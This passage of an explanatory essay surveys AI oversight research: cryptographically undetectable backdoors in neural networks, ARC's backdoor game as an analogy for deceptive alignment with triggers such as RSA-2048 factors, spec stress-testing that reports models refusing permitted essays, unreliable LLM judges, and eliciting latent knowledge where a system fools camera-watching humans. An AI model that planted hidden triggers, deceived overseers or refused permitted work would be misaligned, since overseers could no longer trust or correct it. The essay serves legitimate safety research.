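In a digital signature scheme, a private key produces a signature for a message, and a public key checks whether the signature is valid. Someone who has only the public key can't feasibly produce a valid signature. The company's model contains the public key and changes its answer only when one part of an application is a valid signature for the rest.

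Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the private key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which this model and the original differ. This holds even if the bank can read every weight. Seeing some signed applications also doesn't help anyone sign a new one. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The bank could still become suspicious, because the basic construction does not hide the signature checker and a loan model does not need one. A bank that noticed the checker could refuse to concede even without a counterexample.

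### When the weights give nothing away

A stronger result in the same work removes that clue for two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the bank sees the weights, the data and the random numbers, it can't efficiently tell a tampered network from an untampered one. The proof for one kind assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie modern cryptography, are hard to solve, while the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to detect a fully connected group of points planted in a random graph.

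This is a problem for certification. Suppose honest training produces networks whose answers never change when the input changes slightly. In a tampered network, every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer. An efficient verifier that certifies the honest networks will certify the tampered ones almost as often.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to larger networks, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models as a last step, rewriting them to hide how they work. The required form of obfuscation is still impractical.

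In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that telling a tampered image classifier from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection. Their result covers ordinary pre-trained classifiers with many layers. Sparse PCA detection means deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

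The clean classifier in this proof is the original with random noise added to some of its weights. The noise should not change its answers if the original classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin. In tests, the noisy and original classifiers agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of images. The theorem doesn't rule out that an overseer willing to reject some clean models could try to reject any with unexplained noise in their weights. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures, because the proof shows that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast.

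Three published detectors did little better than chance, flagging tampered and clean classifiers at rates that differed by 12 percentage points on average. However, tampering lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 9.1 points, while noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2. An overseer who knew how accurate a classifier should be would have had reason to distrust some of the tampered ones.

### A game about one input

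Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the overseer an easier job. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether one particular input triggers it. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
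2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. Each case is equally likely.

The defender can read the whole function but never sees the other one for comparison.

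The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a few inputs, call either one the original, and pick one of those inputs as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function had been altered.

The class of functions that each accept a single secret string shows how much the order of the steps matters. If the strings have 20 bits and are all equally likely, the random trigger almost certainly differs from the original function's secret string. The altered function must accept the trigger, so the trigger has to be its secret string. The defender can therefore flag any accepted input. False alarms are very rare because the original accepts a random input with a probability of only 1 in 1,048,576.

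Now suppose the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original function. The attacker picks an original that returns yes only on the trigger, and an altered function that returns yes only on some other random string. In both cases, the defender sees a function that returns no on the input, and can only guess which case it is.

### Defenders with unlimited computing power

Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can win depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider the class of rules that answer yes inside one interval on a line and no outside it. For any two points, there are intervals that contain both, only the first, only the second, and neither. For three points, no interval contains the outer two but not the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

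Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension).

The class of all 256 objectives on three binary features has VC dimension 8. If the attacker picks one at random and reverses its output on the trigger, the two objectives differ on one input in eight, so ε is 1/8. The altered objective is also one of the 256 and is as likely as the original, so the defender can do no better than guess.

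When ε is much smaller, the defender can work out what the original would have answered:

1. Collect the function's answers on some random inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones.
2. Use these answers to predict the answer on the suspect input.
3. Repeat with fresh random inputs and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, flag the input.

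For a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs and has at most a 20% chance of including an altered one. With enough rounds, the defender's overall chance of error is at most about 0.15%.

According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters would therefore need deviations much rarer than one input in a billion.

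### Defenders with limited computing power

The prediction method in the general proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

Some classes, such as decision trees, allow an even faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input's features until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests on the suspect input's path and flag the input if there are too many.

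This works because few inputs reach the end of a long path. Suppose the trigger passes *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that has the same answers to those questions as the trigger, and these are at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. If the trees may differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, then *a* + *b* must be at least 60, so at least one of the paths has 30 or more questions.

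In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a path that long, so a path that long is strong evidence that the tree is the altered one. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, and it needs no examples.

Polynomial-size circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can, are much harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can change a circuit's output on the trigger alone, and that no efficient defender will do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes one-way functions and the same strong form of obfuscation as the work on language models. A defender with unlimited computing power would still win, because one input in 2ⁿ is tiny compared with 1/(VC dimension) for these circuits.

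### Checking inputs as they arrive

An overseer who certifies a model in advance must find the trigger or prove that there isn't one. At run time, the overseer doesn't have to search, because an attacker has to submit the trigger to use it. If the trigger is a secret 128-bit string, the overseer has no realistic hope of finding it by testing in advance, but can easily flag every yes the model gives at run time.

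The bank can also protect itself without finding out whether its model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several randomly altered copies of each application and averaging the results. The trigger stops working if the random changes are larger than the company's. However, a company that knows how large the random changes will be can make its own larger. The averaged answers also stay accurate only if the correct answer rarely changes between similar applications. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that no method of removing backdoors without detecting them can work for every distribution of inputs and still need far fewer examples than training a new model.

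Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct an artificial task on which an attacker can defeat any fixed model trained within a certain budget. They prove that a defender with the same training budget can withstand even stronger attackers if it does some more computation after seeing the input. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions.

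Run-time checks are a continuing burden, because the overseer needs a safe response to every false alarm. The circuit result also shows that these checks can fail. Still, an overseer who can't justify conceding for the whole model may be able to justify it for the current input.

### Hidden deviations without an attacker

The game is also an analogy for a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it detects signs that training is over. The original function stands for a cooperative model, the altered function stands for a deceptive one, and ordinary training takes the place of the attacker.

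Training on examples seems unlikely to produce anything like a signature checker with a secret key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data. Such an attacker can't install a secret trigger rule that is too hard to learn from those labels. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

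Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the models followed it on 86% to 94% of new lists, and defenders predicted it on 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, the models and defenders did no better than chance. The models had merely memorised most of their training examples.

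This doesn't help an overseer find a first trigger, since the defender starts with labelled triggers. A capable model also might not need to learn its trigger from labels. Its trigger could be the appearance of the factors of RSA-2048, as in Hubinger's example.

If nobody can produce an input, ordinary users won't produce it by accident either. The bank is in danger because the company holds the private key. When nobody has tampered with a model, the danger comes from inputs that the overseer couldn't construct during testing but that appear later, such as real news from a future year.

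Honest training can leave faults that no efficient search will find. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) study networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. A trainer who tampers with the matrix gets a secret way to turn any input into a different one with almost the same output. Even an observer with unlimited computing power can barely tell the tampered networks from honestly trained ones.

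Such an observer could check every pair of inputs for these collisions. If honest networks had none, the check would tell the two kinds apart, so nearly all honest networks must have collisions too. No efficient algorithm can find these collisions under standard cryptographic assumptions. However, a collision is a far simpler fault than a hidden objective, and nobody holds the secret in an honest network.

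The voting defence probably wouldn't work against a deceptive model. It works only if retraining doesn't reproduce a deviation at a random place, but if ordinary training produced deception once, it could do so again in every round. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how the model reached its answer. A similar check might detect the part of a network that recognises the end of training, since that part would be active on the trigger but not on most other inputs. They know of few defences of this kind.

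ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated circuits in its proof, but trained networks are already hard to understand. Unlike the defender in the game, the developer has access to the whole training process. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might help in the same way, but how to use it is still an open question.

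## Testing against a written specification, and the limits of the judge

An overseer must find the right input to test, and someone must then decide whether the system's answer is wrong. That decision requires a specification of what the system should do and a judge who can apply it. Software engineers often have both, and for some simple programs they can prove that the program is correct by checking its answers on a finite set of inputs.

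### Testing a finite-state machine

In conformance testing, an engineer checks an implementation against a specification without seeing the implementation's inner workings. The classic case is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and may change state with each input.

No finite set of tests can show that a machine matches its specification without a further assumption. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine could behave correctly for the first N and go wrong afterwards. But a machine needs extra states to delay its fault, so a limit on the number of states rules out long delays. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, proved that with such a limit, a finite set of tests can establish that the machine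 matches its specification on every input sequence.

Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate the method with a four-state machine that reads words made of the letters a and b. It accepts a word if the second-to-last letter is a. Each test joins three pieces:

1. One of the words "", "a", "aa" and "ab", which take the specification to its four states.
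2. Any sequence of at most k + 1 letters, where k is the number of extra states the implementation might have.
3. One of the endings "" and "a", which together distinguish any two of the four states.

Suppose k is 0 and the implementation passes. The first and third pieces show that it has at least four different states, so the tests have reached all of them. The letter in the middle shows where each transition leads. So the implementation has the same transitions as the specification and accepts in the same states. The two therefore agree on every word, however long.

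If the implementation might have extra states, the longer middle sequences must also reach and distinguish them. For this machine, the method produces 15 × 2ᵏ − 1 different tests.

| Extra states allowed | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 15,359 |
| 20 | 15,728,639 |

The number grows faster when there are more possible inputs. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), the worst-case length of a test suite is proportional to pˡn³, where p is the number of inputs, n is the number of states in the specification, and l is one more than the number of extra states. With 13 inputs, each extra state multiplies this bound by 13.

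Chow applied the method by hand to three designs. He derived the tests from each design and assumed that the correct version had no extra states, though the proof also works with the two roles swapped. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 test sequences, which revealed a subtle error that a tester could have missed even after trying every transition or every pair of consecutive transitions.

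Vaandrager and Melse doubt that engineers can usually justify a small limit on extra states, because each yes/no variable added to a program can double the number of states. Three such variables could turn the four-state machine into one with 32 states, and ruling out faults in a machine that large would take about 4 billion tests.

They also prove that some existing test suites cover far more machines than their designers knew. These suites catch every faulty machine in which each state is at most k inputs away from a state reached by the first part of a test. For a model of a network server with 55 states and 13 inputs, setting k to 2 covers machines with up to 9,309 states. The number of tests still multiplies as k grows, and a fault that appears only after a long secret sequence of inputs can go undetected.

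### A proof or an unsuccessful search

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis automates the cycle of proposing, refuting and correcting a program. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) describes a tool that lets a programmer leave parts of a program blank and write a test for the finished version. A solver fills the blanks so that the program works on a small set of inputs. A checker then looks for an input that makes the program fail. If the checker finds one, the solver adds that input to the set and tries again.

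In the simplest example, the program multiplies x by an unknown constant, and the result must equal x + x. If the first input is 0, every constant works, so the solver might propose 5. The checker can refute this with x = 1, which leaves 2 as the only possibility.

A few inputs are usually enough for much larger problems too. For part of the AES encryption cipher, the tool found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying only 600 candidates. Solar-Lezama treats this as a pattern observed in practice, since some programs require the solver to go through every input.

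When the checker finds no counterexample, what the overseer can conclude depends on the checker. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of query. A "correctness query" works like Angluin's equivalence query, so a "yes" proves that the program is correct. With a "counterexample query", the checker may return nothing because it missed a counterexample that exists, so an overseer who then accepts the program is conceding without proof.

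Solar-Lezama's checker gives a proof for all inputs up to a chosen size, but no guarantee for larger ones. Such a proof can take a very long time, as in neural network verification, and it requires a specification that a computer can check.

### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers of language models write their specifications in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells models to assume that users have good intentions and to stay within certain safety limits. Chow, who also allowed informal specifications, had warned that checking test results against a specification might reveal that it is ambiguous or incomplete.

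Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such problems on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, such as "business optimization", and drew 150,000 random pairs. AI models then wrote requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

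Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores. In a set of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three AI judges read the full specification and voted on each answer. In the table, an answer fails if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

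| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column shows that all five models failed more often when their answers varied. This is surprising because, if the specification were clear, a wider variety of answers should make it more likely that at least one complies. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the specification is at fault. Difficult requests could also produce both varied answers and more violations of clear rules, but the researchers' examples include real contradictions. In some cases, refusing a request violates the rule about assuming good intentions, while answering it violates a safety rule. Every possible answer is then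 a counterexample, so an overseer who applied the specification strictly could not accept any model.

Models can also all respond the same way and still be judged to violate the specification. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers count this as a violation because, under the specification, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and its examples include writing a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. But the specification also calls for factual accuracy. The test result doesn't show whether OpenAI should retrain the models or state which rule takes priority.

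In other cases the specification permits too much. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and others only refused. The judges passed every response, so someone who conceded based on this test still wouldn't know whether a model gives useful advice or just refuses.

An overseer could test the rule itself before blaming a model. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a rule's ambiguity by how much people would disagree about whether concrete actions comply with it. To compare two versions of a rule, an AI model writes scenarios that bring out the difference between them, which serve as distinguishing inputs for rules instead of systems.

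### When the judges disagree

The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. One judge flagged 48% of answers, while the other two each flagged about 36%.

Many of these disagreements came from different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One judge passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it factually unreliable. The specification doesn't make clear whether an omission can violate the rule on accuracy.

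The choice of judge can therefore determine whether an overseer concedes. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges assessed GPT-4o's answers to the same 40 probes against the model's own specification. They found violations of the specification's hard constraints in 9, 14 and 17 answers. An overseer willing to tolerate ten such answers would have accepted the model with one judge and rejected it with the other two. The judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so they were more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one was good enough.

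*SpecEval* (2025) tests whether a company's models, its specification and its own AI judge are consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A high score is weak evidence that the model follows the specification if the model and the judge come from the same company, because both may misread a rule in the same way.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity. It concludes that a panel can add variability without becoming reliable.

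A single false alarm from the judge can make an overseer reject a perfect model, just as an error in the answer key for a robot's test can. People can remove false alarms by reviewing the flagged answers, but this won't catch violations that the judge missed.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Some programs are hard to test because nobody knows what they should output. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, discusses such programs. People who write a program to calculate something they can't work out otherwise may have no test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct.

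One substitute is a pseudo-oracle, a second program that someone else writes for the same task. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 12 models works similarly. Both methods miss a mistake that all the programs or models share, because their outputs agree. For example, comparing the five OpenAI models with one another would not have drawn attention to the vaccine essay, since they all refused to write it.

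People can also give unreliable answers to questions that look simple. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* how Lang and Baum tried to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits. The learning algorithm chose its own questions, which were often about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

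Angluin and colleagues therefore study two kinds of faulty teacher. One sometimes answers "I don't know", and the other sometimes gives a wrong label. An adversary chooses the affected inputs, and the teacher always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating a question doesn't help.

For the first kind of teacher, they consider a looser standard of success that lets the learner give any label to the "I don't know" inputs. If no person can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it may not matter how the learner labels it. An overseer could apply this standard to a language model by leaving out cases that the specification doesn't settle. But leaving out cases that have a right answer the judge fails to see would be dangerous, because they could include a harmful deviation.

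Angluin and colleagues prove that a learner can identify finite automata and decision trees exactly even when some labels are wrong. The time this takes grows polynomially with the number and length of the mislabelled inputs. The proof assumes that the answers to equivalence queries remain correct, so if a counterexample contradicts an earlier label, the learner knows that the label was wrong. An overseer whose judge can't recognise counterexamples can't correct labels this way.

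### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system may have information showing that an answer is wrong when its judge doesn't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

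Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, so a person watching it would approve. But the predictor can only predict the video correctly if its internal calculations account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

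People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. At least two reporters would fit all of those answers:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor knows into terms that people use. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, and the translator would use this to work out whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
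- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator differ only when a person would be fooled, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer who misses subtle bugs. In those cases, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that all is well. If people made any mistakes in the labels, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

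#### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game that applies the counterexample-or-concede rule to training strategies:

1. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. A breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people reason.
3. The builder states which reporter the training should produce there.
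4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that this couldn't happen. If the argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker's example only counts if the reporter understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. The example must be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. The researchers at first set aside the kind of deceptive reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity to prevent it.

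The first strategy is to train on easy questions and hope that the reporter stays honest on hard ones. The breaker refutes it with the human simulator.

The builder then proposes that one person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator labels the result correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer now loses points.

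The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a far more careful observer, one who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter gets the operator's cases right, but its answers are still based only on the video and the actions, interpreted using human ideas about the world. It can be wrong when the predictor models a form of tampering that no person would think of.

The researchers want to find a strategy for which they can't think of a counterexample "despite trying hard". Success would be a concession rather than a proof, but they say such a strategy would be ready to test in practice.

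### Helping the judge

One proposal for helping the judge is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides who wins. The judge then has to check a counterexample instead of finding one, so someone who would never notice tampering with a camera might recognise it once a debater points to the step where it happens.

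In an experiment from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. After hearing a debate between two models that could read the story, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Debate is harder when the argument is too long to check in full. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, so the opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof requires the argument to be stable, which means roughly that small errors about individual steps don't change the conclusion.

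AI judges are also easy to influence. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks. Simple pushback made them change between 25% and 71% of their verdicts, and an AI model that tried to persuade them raised this to between 62% and 91%. When pressure changed verdicts, it nearly always made them less accurate overall. The judges heard no opposing side, so the experiment doesn't measure how well debate works, but it suggests that a debate with an AI judge depends heavily on the honest debater answering every misleading argument.

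Christiano and colleagues argue that debate would not solve their problem even if it worked as intended. It would let people label more situations correctly, but the predictor might still contain information that people couldn't discover even with debate. A reporter could then learn to predict what people would conclude after a debate, and its answers would match the direct translator's on every label people could give. So the researchers also looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, but they found counterexamples to the methods they considered.
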